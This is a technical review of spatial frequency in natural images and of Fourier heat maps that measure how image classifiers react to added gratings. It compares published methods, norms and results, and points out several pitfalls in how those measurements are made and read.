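# Measuring how sensitive image models are to spatial frequency, and how the measurements mislead

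## Spatial frequency and the spectrum of natural images

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that a pattern completes over a given distance. The slow change of brightness across a clear sky has a low spatial frequency, while fur, small print and the grain of a photograph have high ones. Vision scientists have long used spatial frequency to describe what people can and cannot see. Machine-learning researchers use it to study image classifiers, the programs (today mostly neural networks) that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "clock". They want to know which frequencies a classifier relies on and which ones lead it to make mistakes, partly because classifiers often fail on noisy or blurred pictures that people recognise easily. All the tests use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its frequencies, and all are complicated by the fact that low frequencies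 are far stronger than high ones in photographs.

### An image as a sum of gratings

A grating is a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The University of Auckland's teaching page *Spatial Frequency Domain* gives the brightness of a vertical grating at horizontal position x, in an image N pixels wide, as a mean value plus A sin((2π/N)ux + θ), where u is the number of complete cycles across the image. The amplitude A sets how far the brightness departs from the mean, and the phase θ sets where the stripes lie. Changing θ by half a cycle swaps the light and dark stripes.

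Any greyscale image equals a sum of such gratings at various frequencies and orientations. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds them. For an image x with N pixels on each side, it computes one coefficient for each pair of whole numbers (u, v):

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/N}$$

The sum multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a wave that completes u cycles from left to right and v cycles from top to bottom. The products add up where the image varies in step with the wave and cancel elsewhere. The result is a complex number whose size gives the wave's amplitude in the image and whose angle gives its phase. The wave's spatial frequency, regardless of orientation, is f = √(u² + v²) cycles per image. The coefficient at (0, 0) holds only the average brightness. For colour images, researchers usually transform the red, green and blue channels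 separately.

A single complex wave cannot be printed as an image, because its values have an imaginary part. In the transform of a real image, the coefficients therefore come in symmetric pairs. The coefficient at (−u, −v) has the same size as the one at (u, v) and the opposite phase angle, so the imaginary parts cancel and the two waves add up to one ordinary grating. A plot of the coefficients' sizes, with the low frequencies at its centre, looks the same after half a turn. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and 50,176 complex coefficients. Each coefficient consists of two real numbers, but the symmetry halves the number of independent values, which leaves 50,176, the same as the number of pixels.

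The pixel grid limits how fine a grating can be. One cycle needs at least two pixels, a light and a dark one, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, its Nyquist frequency. A grating of 113 cycles, sampled at the same 224 points, can yield exactly the pixel values of a grating of 111 cycles, an error called aliasing. Diagonal gratings can reach about 158 cycles per image, since u and v can each reach 112. Images in CIFAR-10, a popular test collection, are 32 pixels wide, so the limit along each axis is 16 cycles, and "high frequency" in a CIFAR-10 experiment may be coarse for a larger photograph.

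The useful unit for a human viewer is cycles per degree of visual angle, which depends on how large the image appears to the viewer. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with people who saw images 3 degrees wide. At that size, one cycle per image is a third of a cycle per degree, and 112 cycles per image is about 37 cycles per degree. Doubling the viewing distance doubles every figure in cycles per degree but doesn't change the classifier's input.

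The amplitude spectrum of an image lists the sizes of its Fourier coefficients, and the power spectrum lists the squares of those sizes. Neither records phase. Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001) point out in *Natural image statistics for computer graphics* that discarding phase discards the positions of edges and objects, and Yoonessi and Kingdom (2008) attribute most of the visible structure of natural scenes to the phase spectrum. Scrambling the phases of a street scene while keeping every amplitude produces a cloudy texture with no street in it. The amount of energy in a frequency band therefore doesn't measure how much recognisable content the band carries.

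### Energy, norms and filters

Parseval's theorem ties the two descriptions together. With the transform as defined above,

$$\sum_{m,n} |x(m,n)|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v} |F(u,v)|^2$$

The left side is the image's energy summed over pixels, the right side is its energy summed over frequencies, and the factor 1/N² only corrects for how the transform scales its output. The equality also holds for any perturbation added to an image. Its energy is the same whether we sum over pixels or frequencies, and we can divide that energy among frequency bands without losing any or counting any twice.

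The square root of this energy, the sum of the squared pixel changes, is the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation. The other common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. Perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm can have very different ℓ∞ norms. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), suppose every pixel of a 224×224 greyscale image changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is about 0.004 and its ℓ2 norm is about 0.88. Changing one pixel by 0.88 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 224 times as large. Parseval's theorem covers only the ℓ2 norm. The power spectrum alone does not determine the largest pixel change, which also depends on phase, or how the gratings line up.

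A filter multiplies each Fourier coefficient by some factor and then transforms the result back into pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and blurs the image. A high-pass filter keeps the high ones and leaves mostly fine outlines and texture, while a band-pass filter keeps a range in between. Papers implement these filters differently, so "low-pass" can refer to rather different treatments. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set to zero every coefficient outside a square centred on the lowest or the highest frequency, which gives an abrupt cut-off and lets through somewhat finer gratings on the diagonal than along the axes. Wolff and colleagues use a Gaussian blur, which has no sharp cut-off. With a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels in a 224-pixel image, it halves the amplitude at about 17 cycles per image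 and weakens higher frequencies progressively more. They also shrink images to 64 pixels and enlarge them again, which removes most of what lies above 32 cycles per image.

Vision scientists usually measure the width of a frequency band in octaves. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 7 to 14 cycles per image is one octave and 56 to 112 is another, although the second is eight times as wide in cycles per image.

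### The 1/f spectrum

White noise, in which every pixel takes an independent random value, has on average the same power at every frequency. Photographs have more power at low frequencies than at high ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads, digitised them at 256 by 256 pixels, and corrected for the blur of the lens and the film development. He then averaged the amplitude over all orientations and plotted it against frequency on logarithmic axes. All six curves were roughly straight lines with a slope of −1, so amplitude falls as 1/f and power as 1/f². Burton and Moorhead (1987) found the same approximate relation in digitised terrain scenes. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, traces the power law to earlier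 measurements of television signals, which Deriugin published in 1957.

Field uses scale invariance to explain why photographs of different scenes, such as a wood and a hillside, have similar spectra. When a camera backs away from a surface, the detail on that surface shifts to higher frequencies in the image. If scenes have no preferred viewing distance, their statistics should stay the same under this shift, and a 1/f amplitude spectrum is the one that does. Ruderman adds a plausible mechanism, that objects can stand at any distance and so appear at any size. Field called the 1/f description "by no means perfect" and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions.

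Later studies quantified the spread, usually by reporting the exponent α in power ∝ 1/f^α, where Field's rule corresponds to α = 2. Ruderman photographed a wood in New Jersey with two lenses, to cover a wider range of frequencies, and found α = 1.81 over nearly two and a half orders of magnitude. For beach images he gives about 2.3. Reinhard and colleagues randomly selected 133 images from a database of some 4,000 calibrated outdoor photographs and measured 1.88 with a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the 1.87 ± 0.43 for the whole database. Two small sets of computer-rendered scenes, mostly interiors, had exponents of 1.92 and 1.97.

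The average is stable, but the standard deviation is above 0.4, so many ordinary photographs are well away from 2. *Natural image statistics and visual processing* (van der Schaaf, 1998) reports that both the total power and its fall with frequency vary considerably between images, and between orientations within an image. Horizontal and vertical gratings tend to be the strongest. Reinhard and colleagues mention the horizon and tree trunks as likely reasons, and note that sky has very different statistics from trees.

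The exponent also depends a little on technique. Reinhard and colleagues cut a 512-pixel square from each picture, subtracted the mean brightness, and faded the picture out towards its borders before taking the Fourier transform. The discrete Fourier transform treats an image as a repeating tile, so without the fading, a bright left edge and a dark right edge would create a sharp step that was not in the scene. They fitted their line to the lowest 127 of the 256 available frequencies because the camera's blur, noise and aliasing distort the rest. Their fits therefore leave out the top octave, which is the subject of most arguments about "high-frequency" networks.

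Some researchers use "1/f" to describe the amplitude spectrum, and others use it for the power spectrum. Wolff and colleagues describe a spectrum of roughly 1/f and a power of roughly 1/f². *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026), a study of which frequencies can be recovered from a network's internal representations, refers to an "approximate 1/f power spectrum". It cites a 1996 paper by van der Schaaf and van Hateren, but van der Schaaf's own thesis describes a 1/f² power spectrum. The study's results don't depend on the phrase, because Kitessa and Zhao compute the energy in each band from the images themselves. But a reader who took the phrase literally and built noise to match would get noise whose power falls too slowly with frequency. Graham and Field (2008) note that the slope of the amplitude spectrum is half the slope of the power spectrum, so converting is easy once one knows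 which is meant. From here on, "1/f spectrum" means that amplitude falls as 1/f and power as 1/f².

### Equal energy in every octave

Each high-frequency coefficient of a natural image has almost no power, but there are many more coefficients at high frequencies than at low ones. On the plane of (u, v) values, all gratings with frequencies between f and 2f lie in a ring around the centre, with area π(4f² − f²) = 3πf². Moving up one octave doubles f, which makes the ring four times as large, while the power of each coefficient falls to a quarter. The total power in each octave therefore stays about the same.

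Field writes this as an integral. If g(f) is the power at frequency f, a thin ring of width df has energy 2πf · g(f) · df, and for a fixed n the total energy from f to nf is the same for every f only when g(f) = k/f². The values for a 224-pixel image with an exact 1/f amplitude spectrum are as follows, with all powers and energies relative to the 7–14 octave.

| Octave (cycles per image) | Coefficients in the ring | Natural image: power per coefficient | Natural image: energy in the octave | White noise: energy in the octave |
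|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–14 | about 460 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14–28 | about 1,850 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| 28–56 | about 7,400 | 1/16 | 1 | 16 |
| 56–112 | about 29,600 | 1/64 | 1 | 64 |

The corners of the square, where diagonal gratings exceed 112 cycles, hold roughly 10,800 more coefficients. When these are included, about 80 percent of the energy of white noise lies above 56 cycles per image, compared with about 15 percent for an ideal natural image, excluding average brightness. Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to natural images, so they can treat Gaussian noise, a form of white noise, as a high-frequency disturbance even though its spectrum is flat.

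Equal energy per octave describes a large collection of photographs fairly well but predicts any single photograph poorly. When Field summed the energy in each octave, his six images varied, though no band consistently held more than the others. With a power exponent of α, each octave holds 2^(2−α) times the energy of the one below it, so energy rises by 14 percent per octave for Ruderman's wood and falls by about 19 percent for his beaches. If the power law held up to the highest frequencies, an image one standard deviation shallower than the average of the outdoor database (α = 1.44) would have about three times as much energy in the top octave as in the 7–14 octave. An image one standard deviation steeper than average would have about half as much.

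Forgetting that the number of frequency components in a ring grows with frequency can change a calculation substantially. Reading "1/f" as the fall-off of power rather than amplitude is one way to make this mistake, because power falling as 1/f would give each octave of an image twice the energy of the one below. In another example, Wolff and colleagues measure how closely a blur filter matches human contrast sensitivity, which is how faint a grating people can detect at each frequency. They weight the mismatch at each frequency by 1/f², to reflect the spectrum of natural images, and integrate along a single frequency axis from 1/3 to 42.58 cycles per degree. The lowest of the seven octaves in that range therefore gets half the total weight, whereas weighting by the energy of whole rings would give each octave a seventh. There are reasons one might use the first weighting, but it doesn't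 match how energy is distributed across frequencies in a two-dimensional image.

### Using a frequency and being disturbed by it

Researchers who call a model "sensitive to high frequencies" may mean that it uses fine detail, so removing that detail lowers its accuracy, or that it makes more errors when a fine pattern is added to the image. These two tests can give different results for the same model.

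Yin and colleagues ran experiments of both kinds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they trained and tested networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy was above 30 percent on low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour, and about 50 percent on high-pass images in which people can see almost nothing. Both ends of the spectrum evidently carry information that a network can learn to use. A network trained on ordinary photographs may not use the same information, since the networks in this experiment had no other information available. In the other kind of experiment, they added one grating at a time to the test images of a network trained on ordinary photographs, which is the procedure behind the Fourier heat map. They found high error rates for all but the lowest frequencies.

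A network could give that second result without using fine detail at all, because fine gratings are faint in its training images but not in the test. Yin and colleagues gave every added grating the same ℓ2 norm. If amplitude in photographs falls as 1/f, a grating at 56 cycles per image is eight times as large, relative to what a photograph normally contains at that frequency, as one with the same norm at 7 cycles.

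## Fourier heat maps: error when one grating is added

Each cell in a Fourier heat map represents one grating, and its colour shows the classifier's error rate on test images with that grating added. Yin and colleagues named the method and gave it its usual form. At about the same time, two researchers in Tokyo developed nearly the same test from a theory of why certain networks should be sensitive to gratings. The two teams seem to disagree about which frequencies raise the error rate most on ImageNet, mostly because they drew their maps differently.

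### Building the map

The method needs a trained classifier, labelled test images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a norm v that stays the same for every cell.

1. Choose a cell (i, j) and build the grating U(i,j), which completes i cycles from left to right and j cycles from top to bottom and has an ℓ2 norm of 1.
2. For each test image, draw a random sign r, either +1 or −1, separately for the red, green and blue channels.
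3. Add r·v·U(i,j) to each channel.
4. Classify the altered images and compute the share that the model gets wrong.
5. Enter this error rate in cell (i, j) and move on to the next grating.

Yin and colleagues define U(i,j) by its Fourier transform, which has non-zero coefficients only at (i, j) and at the mirror position (−i, −j). Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the grating as a cosine instead and state that the two implementations are equivalent. For an image N pixels wide and high, the cosine is

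$$U_{i,j}(x,y)=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{N}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(ix+jy)}{N}-\frac{\pi}{4}\right)$$

The factor √2/N makes the norm equal to 1. With v = 4 on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the grating raises or lowers each channel value by up to 0.18 (about 45/255). With v = 15.7 on a 224-pixel image, the change is up to 0.10 (about 25/255). These stripes are plainly visible, though Yin and colleagues note that ImageNet pictures keep their recognisable content even at a norm of 24.

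When the random signs agree in all three colour channels, which happens for one image in four, the stripes are light and dark. Otherwise they are coloured, for instance green against magenta. Soklaski and colleagues test both random signs and the same sign in every channel. The cell at (0, 0) corresponds to a uniform change of brightness or tint, with no stripes.

Since (i, j) and (−i, −j) describe the same stripes, researchers measure one of the two cells and copy the result to the other. A CIFAR-10 map has 1,024 cells but at most 544 separate measurements. A complete map for 224-pixel images needs 25,312 gratings, and testing each one on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 1.3 billion classifications per model. The amount of computation is probably why many published ImageNet maps are incomplete or use few images.

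### The effect of training

Yin and colleagues tested three copies of a Wide ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images with gratings of norm 4 added. One copy had ordinary training, one was trained on images with Gaussian noise, and one had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes optimised to cause mistakes. The copy with ordinary training did well only at the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors than it did at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest.

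The results were similar on ImageNet with ResNet-50, another convolutional network, at norm 15.7 on the whole validation set. Noise training again lowered the error at higher frequencies and raised it at the lowest. A network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, had the largest area of low error around the centre of its map. For the standard-trained network, some gratings at norm 15.7 cut accuracy from 76 percent to below 30 percent, and some at norm 24 cut it to below 10 percent.

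The gain at high frequencies is large and hard to dispute. The loss at the lowest frequencies is less certain, because a heat map shows total error, including the errors a model makes on unaltered images. The standard-trained network misclassifies 3.7 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images, the noise-trained network 6.3 percent, and the adversarially trained network nearly 13 percent. The adversarially trained network would therefore show the highest error even if the grating had no effect.

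Yin and colleagues also added noise of norm 8, confined to a square three cells wide at the centre of the spectrum. With this noise, the standard-trained network had less than half the error rate of either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network. Its error rate was already that far below the adversarially trained network's without any noise. But it started at about 0.6 times the noise-trained network's, so the low-frequency noise did widen that gap. Subtracting each model's clean error from its map would show how much of the error at low frequencies comes from the gratings.

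### Why gratings might be the most sensitive directions

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, wanted to explain universal adversarial perturbations, which are fixed patterns that change a network's predictions on a large share of all images. Their explanation starts from convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Suppose that the image wraps around, so that a kernel running off the right edge comes back in on the left. If the input is a single complex wave of frequency (u, v), the output at position (m, n) is

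$$\sum_{a,b}k(a,b)\,e^{2\pi i(u(m-a)+v(n-b))/N}=\hat{k}(u,v)\,e^{2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

where k(a,b) are the kernel's weights and k̂(u,v) is their Fourier transform. The factor k̂(u,v) doesn't depend on the position, so the output is the same wave with a new amplitude and phase. Convolution can strengthen, weaken or shift a grating, but it cannot turn one frequency into another.

Real layers have several input and output channels, so at each frequency a small matrix describes how the wave's amplitudes in the input channels combine into its amplitudes in the output channels. Stacking layers multiplies their matrices at each frequency. The input change that the stack amplifies most is a single grating with a particular mix of colours. Its frequency is the one whose matrix can stretch its input the most, as measured by the matrix's largest singular value. Tsuzuku and Sato prove this for any number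 of stacked layers that move the kernel one pixel at a time (stride 1) and contain no nonlinear step. The result still holds with normalisation layers at test time and with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

The most sensitive frequency depends on the trained weights, so the proof does not determine it. The proof also allows any mix of colours, but Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments put the same grating in all three channels, so they may miss a more damaging coloured grating.

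Most networks also contain layers with a stride above 1. A layer with stride 2 keeps every second position, so a 224-pixel image becomes 112 pixels wide. Gratings of 10 and 102 cycles then produce identical values because of aliasing. Tsuzuku and Sato show that the most sensitive direction of such a layer is a combination of the waves that coincide, four of them for stride 2. The same is true of average pooling, which replaces each patch by its mean. They call this a combination of "a few" Fourier basis functions, but the number grows quickly with depth. ResNet-50 shrinks a 224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, a total stride of 32. By the same reasoning, one sensitive direction of a linear network with that stride could mix 32², or 1,024, waves.

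The argument fails for networks with nonlinear steps. Most networks set negative values to zero after each convolution, which turns a single grating into a mixture of frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato accept that the linear approximation may fail in deep networks and expect only that gratings will still disturb the internal layers strongly. That disturbance may not change the predicted class. Many networks end by averaging each channel over the whole image. In a purely linear stride-1 network, that average would cancel every grating, since the light and dark stripes sum to zero, and no added grating could change the predicted class. The errors that gratings cause in networks with this averaging therefore depend on larger strides and nonlinear steps, which the simplest version of the theory leaves out.

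The proofs also don't cover max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max-pooling mixes the frequencies, which would explain why two of their networks, LeNet and DenseNet, resisted gratings better than the others. But VGG networks also use max-pooling, and the one they tested was among the easiest to disturb on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

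### Testing the theory

Tsuzuku and Sato's test differs from the recipe above in several ways. They limit the ℓ∞ norm, add the same grating to every channel with a fixed phase and no random sign, and clip the result to the allowed pixel range. They record the fool ratio, which is the share of predictions that change, instead of the error. They draw one new minibatch (a small random group of images) for each frequency and classify it with and without the grating.

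For ImageNet, they averaged the maps of four networks, picked the frequency with the highest fool ratio, and applied a single grating at that frequency to every image and every network. The table compares this grating with random noise under the same ℓ∞ limit.

| Network | Random noise, 10/255 | Grating, 10/255 | Random noise, 20/255 | Grating, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
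| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 68.5% |
| VGG16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 19.7% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 16.7% | 63.5% |

If the noise is uniform within the limit, its ℓ2 norm is about 18 percent smaller than the grating's. This difference cannot explain the gap, because doubling the noise still leaves every network below 20 percent. The best universal perturbations an earlier team computed for these networks reached 46 to 65 percent at 10/255, somewhat above the grating. Computing them required access to a network and optimisation over training images, while finding the grating required only the predicted labels.

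On the smaller image collections, Tsuzuku and Sato chose a separate frequency for each network. The fool ratios ranged from 51 to 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 72 to 96 percent on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the grating hardly affected three of the four networks but changed 90 percent of the predictions of the fourth, a Wide ResNet. Random noise alone changed 56 percent of the Wide ResNet's predictions, so that network was fragile in general.

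Two comparisons test whether models are especially sensitive to gratings. In the first, Tsuzuku and Sato changed single pixels by as much as the pixel range allows and found fool ratios of almost zero on every dataset. The comparison is reasonably fair on CIFAR-10, because a grating at their limit of 10/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.9 per channel and a single-pixel change has a norm of at most 1. On ImageNet, the grating's norm is about twelve times that of the largest single-pixel change, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the direction of a change matters, as opposed to its size.

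The second comparison replaces the convolutional network with a multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer unit connects to every pixel and no kernel slides across the image. With two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the perceptron had flatter maps on most of the small collections and no strongly sensitive regions. That fits the theory, although a perceptron also differs from a convolutional network in accuracy and in the features it learns. Later maps weaken the case that convolution alone causes the sensitivity. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) maps a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer, both trained on ImageNet. It describes the ResNet as very sensitive at low and middle-high frequencies and reports consistent observations for the transformer. Transformers rely mainly on attention, which relates distant parts of an image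 to one another, but the compact transformer also has convolutional layers at its input, so its map cannot show whether the sensitivity arises without convolution.

Tsuzuku and Sato also explain why sensitive cells lie next to each other. They trained single layers with 3-by-3 kernels to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen grating, and each layer responded nearly as strongly to gratings of similar frequency, because kernels this small cannot separate close frequencies. Heat maps are therefore smooth partly because the kernels are small, and a single bright cell among dark neighbours is more likely to be sampling noise.

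### The apparent disagreement over ImageNet

Yin and colleagues describe a standard-trained ImageNet network as highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato describe their ImageNet networks as sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. Both teams tested a ResNet-50 with gratings of similar peak strength, about 25/255 and 20/255 respectively.

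The maps cover different frequency ranges. Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet figure shows only the central 63 by 63 cells, which extend to 31 of the possible 112 cycles per image along each axis. It omits about 92 percent of all cells and nearly the top two octaves, so "all but the lowest frequencies" refers to gratings that Tsuzuku and Sato would call low or middle. Yin and colleagues show the full range in an appendix, at the much larger norm of 40, and report error of at least 95 percent in a large area around the centre, where the frequencies are lowest. That agrees with Tsuzuku and Sato, who also found the most damage at low and middle frequencies.

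The two papers also lay out their heat maps differently, so anyone who compares the figures without reading the captions will get the frequencies backwards. A standard Fourier transform puts the zero-frequency coefficient in a corner of its output and the highest frequencies in the middle. Tsuzuku and Sato keep this order, while Yin and colleagues move the low frequencies to the centre, as most later papers do. Low error at the centre and high error around it therefore means robustness to coarse gratings in Yin and colleagues' figure and to fine gratings in Tsuzuku and Sato's.

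On CIFAR-10, both teams' maps cover the full range of frequencies but still look different. Tsuzuku and Sato find distinct sensitive regions, while Yin and colleagues find high error almost everywhere. The strength of the gratings matters here, since Yin and colleagues use a norm of 4, more than four times Tsuzuku and Sato's 0.9.

### Saturation and averages

Soklaski and colleagues measured how a CIFAR-10 map changes as the norm rises, testing every frequency at four norms on three Wide ResNets. One network had ordinary training. Another was trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, and the third with a version of AugMix that includes gratings among the alterations. The table gives the mean error over all gratings, with the error for the worst grating in brackets.

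| Norm | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMix with gratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% (83%) | 12% (38%) | 6% (8%) |
| 2 | 46% (88%) | 28% (83%) | 9% (15%) |
| 3 | 60% (90%) | 42% (89%) | 13% (27%) |
| 4 | 68% (90%) | 53% (90%) | 19% (44%) |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that guesses is wrong 90 percent of the time. At norm 1, the ordinary network has a mean error of 24 percent and a worst-case error of 83 percent, so a few frequencies cause most of the added error. Tsuzuku and Sato saw the same pattern of distinct regions. At norm 4, the worst cells have reached 90 percent error and the others are approaching it, as in Yin and colleagues' map.

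Saturation can also hide a difference between models. In the worst cell, AugMix looks 45 points better than ordinary training at norm 1 but no better at norm 4. At a very low norm, every cell is instead close to the clean error. A map at one norm shows differences only at frequencies where the models' errors are between these limits, so two maps at different norms are much more informative than one.

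Averages over a map are weighted towards fine gratings, because about 80 percent of the cells on a CIFAR-10 map lie above 8 cycles per image. The mean errors in the table therefore mainly reflect these high frequencies, and so does a reader's impression of how much of a map is red. When Soklaski and colleagues trained with gratings, they drew the frequency uniformly, because drawing cells at random would have favoured fine stripes.

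### Phase, clipping and sampling

Each cell tests only one position of the stripes. Soklaski and colleagues use a phase of π/4 throughout, and Tsuzuku and Sato's formula reduces to the same phase. A random sign only swaps the light and dark stripes, so stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle never appear. For fine gratings, such a shift is about a pixel and should hardly matter in an average over many images. For the coarsest gratings, phase determines whether the whole middle of the picture, where the object usually is, becomes lighter or darker, or has an edge running through it. Testing one phase is therefore least adequate near zero frequency, where Yin and colleagues report that noise training increases error.

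Soklaski and colleagues trained their third network on gratings that excluded the phase π/4, then tested it only at that phase. Its error at norm 1 was only 6 percent, so that network's robustness carried over from one phase to another. This result does not show how a network without such training would behave. One remedy would be to use the mirrored half of the map, which now repeats the same numbers, to show the error for the grating shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

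Implementations clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so the perturbation is often not a pure grating. On a white sky, only the dark stripes remain. A sine wave clipped this way consists of a uniform shift of about a third of the original amplitude, the original grating at half its amplitude, a new grating at twice the frequency with about a fifth of the original amplitude, and weaker gratings at higher even multiples. A test at 10 cycles per image therefore adds some energy at zero and at 20 cycles in very bright or very dark areas. The effect grows with the perturbation's norm and is strongest for datasets such as MNIST, where most of each image is black background.

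The fool ratio is the share of predictions that change when the grating is added, while the error is the share that are wrong. A change from one wrong class to another raises the fool ratio but not the error, and a correction of an earlier mistake raises the fool ratio while lowering the error. The fool ratio is therefore always at least as large as the change in error. When the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 falls from 76 percent to below 30, at least 46 percent of its predictions must have changed, which is consistent with the 68.5 percent that Tsuzuku and Sato report for theirs.

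A fool ratio of zero can mean either that a network is very robust or that it is broken and gives the same answer to every image. Tsuzuku and Sato's VGG network for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had a fool ratio of 0.0 percent under both random noise and the worst grating. Only its accuracy on clean images can distinguish the two cases.

Small samples add noise to each cell. At a true error rate of 50 percent, 1,000 images give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A minibatch of 128, the size Tsuzuku and Sato used for training on small images, would give 4.4 points. Because they drew a new minibatch for every frequency, some of the variation between neighbouring cells comes from the images rather than the gratings. Using the same images for every frequency would remove much of that image-related variation.

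The highest value in a heat map is likely to be too high, because it is picked from several hundred noisy values. Tsuzuku and Sato's figures are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, their maps for VGG and the Wide ResNet reached nearly 90 percent, but the selected gratings had fool ratios of 72 to 82 percent when evaluated separately. On CIFAR-100, the maps reached 99 percent and the separate fool ratios were 94 to 96 percent.

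Two maps with the same stated norm can use gratings of different strength. Yin and colleagues draw r from two values, −1 and 1. Vaish and colleagues describe drawing it uniformly from between −1 and 1, with r and the strength v set separately for each channel. If their code follows that description, half of all draws have less than half the nominal strength, and the root-mean-square norm is only 58 percent of v. Each cell would then average over weak and strong gratings, and the map would show lower error than one made with Yin and colleagues' method at the same v. Comparisons within Vaish and colleagues' study still hold, because every model was tested with the same distribution. They found that adding gratings to the training images made models more robust, especially at middle-high frequencies.

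### Other outputs and newer models

The same gratings can measure changes inside a network. Yin and colleagues fill each cell with the average distance between a layer's output for the clean image and its output for the altered one:

$$Z_h[i,j]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\left\lVert z_h(X^{(\ell)})-z_h(\tilde{X}^{(\ell)}_{i,j})\right\rVert$$

Here z_h is the output of layer h, X^(ℓ) is one of n test images, and the tilde marks its altered version. They drew these maps at five depths of a Wide ResNet, from the first convolution to the logits, the scores from which the network picks a class. Layer maps are closer than error maps to the quantity in Tsuzuku and Sato's theory, and they have no ceiling at chance level. However, their scale is arbitrary, since doubling all the logits doubles every cell of the final map without changing any prediction. Two models' maps should therefore be compared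 by shape rather than by raw value.

Other researchers have replaced the classifier with other kinds of models. *F-Drop&Match* (2021) applies Tsuzuku and Sato's gratings to discriminators, the networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones while an image generator trains against them. Each cell holds the change in the discriminator's output, and the discriminators were sensitive at high frequencies. *Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests compression methods and records in each cell how closely the decompressed picture matches its target.

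Recent papers mostly use heat maps of classifiers to compare training methods. *FastDINOv2* (2025) tests a faster version of DINOv2, a method that trains image models without labels. The faster version starts with coarse image content and adds detail later. Its map has much lower error than the baseline's near the centre and lower error in the medium and high bands, but higher error at what the paper calls mid-to-high frequencies. The paper gives no numerical limits for these bands, so it is hard to tell which frequencies have lower error and which have higher error.

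*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) sets a boundary between low and high frequencies. It compares CIFAR-10 networks that have lost 90 percent of their weights and reports how much their performance degrades in each band. The low band contains the 145 cells where |i| + |j| is at most 8, and the high band contains the other 879. The boundary is a diamond, so a diagonal grating of 6.4 cycles per image counts as high even though a vertical one of 8 cycles counts as low.

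Full grating maps take a lot of compute for large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and two recent studies of such models use bands of random noise instead. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) first measures how well two InternVL3 models detect faint patterns at each frequency, then adds noise of equal root-mean-square size in one frequency band at a time. Both models lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies where they detected patterns best.

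*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that low-pass, high-pass and full-spectrum noise each changed about half of its models' answers, and takes this as evidence of sensitivity across the spectrum. Its formula filters the noise and then multiplies it by a fixed factor. Unless there is a rescaling step in between, the low-pass noise has less energy than the full-spectrum noise, so equal rates of change would mean that the models are more sensitive to low frequencies per unit of energy.

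## How large to make each perturbation: norms, budgets and the natural-image spectrum

To compare frequencies with a Fourier heat map, the experimenter must first choose a budget, the rule that sets how strong the grating is at each frequency. Yin and colleagues gave every grating the same ℓ2 norm, and Tsuzuku and Sato gave every grating the same ℓ∞ limit. The same network can look most sensitive to fine stripes under one reasonable budget and to coarse stripes under another.

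### From norm to amplitude

Take a grating A cos θ on one colour channel of N by N pixels, with θ = 2π(ix + jy)/N − φ at pixel (x, y). Because cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, its squared ℓ2 norm is

$$v^2=\sum_{x,y}A^2\cos^2\theta=\frac{A^2N^2}{2}+\frac{A^2}{2}\sum_{x,y}\cos 2\theta$$

The last sum is zero because it runs over a grating of twice the frequency, whose light and dark stripes cancel across the image. The first term then gives the amplitude, A = v√2/N.

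When N is even, the stripes do not cancel in four cases: the constant image at (0, 0) and the gratings at (N/2, 0), (0, N/2) and (N/2, N/2), which alternate between two values from one pixel to the next. In all four, every pixel changes by v/N.

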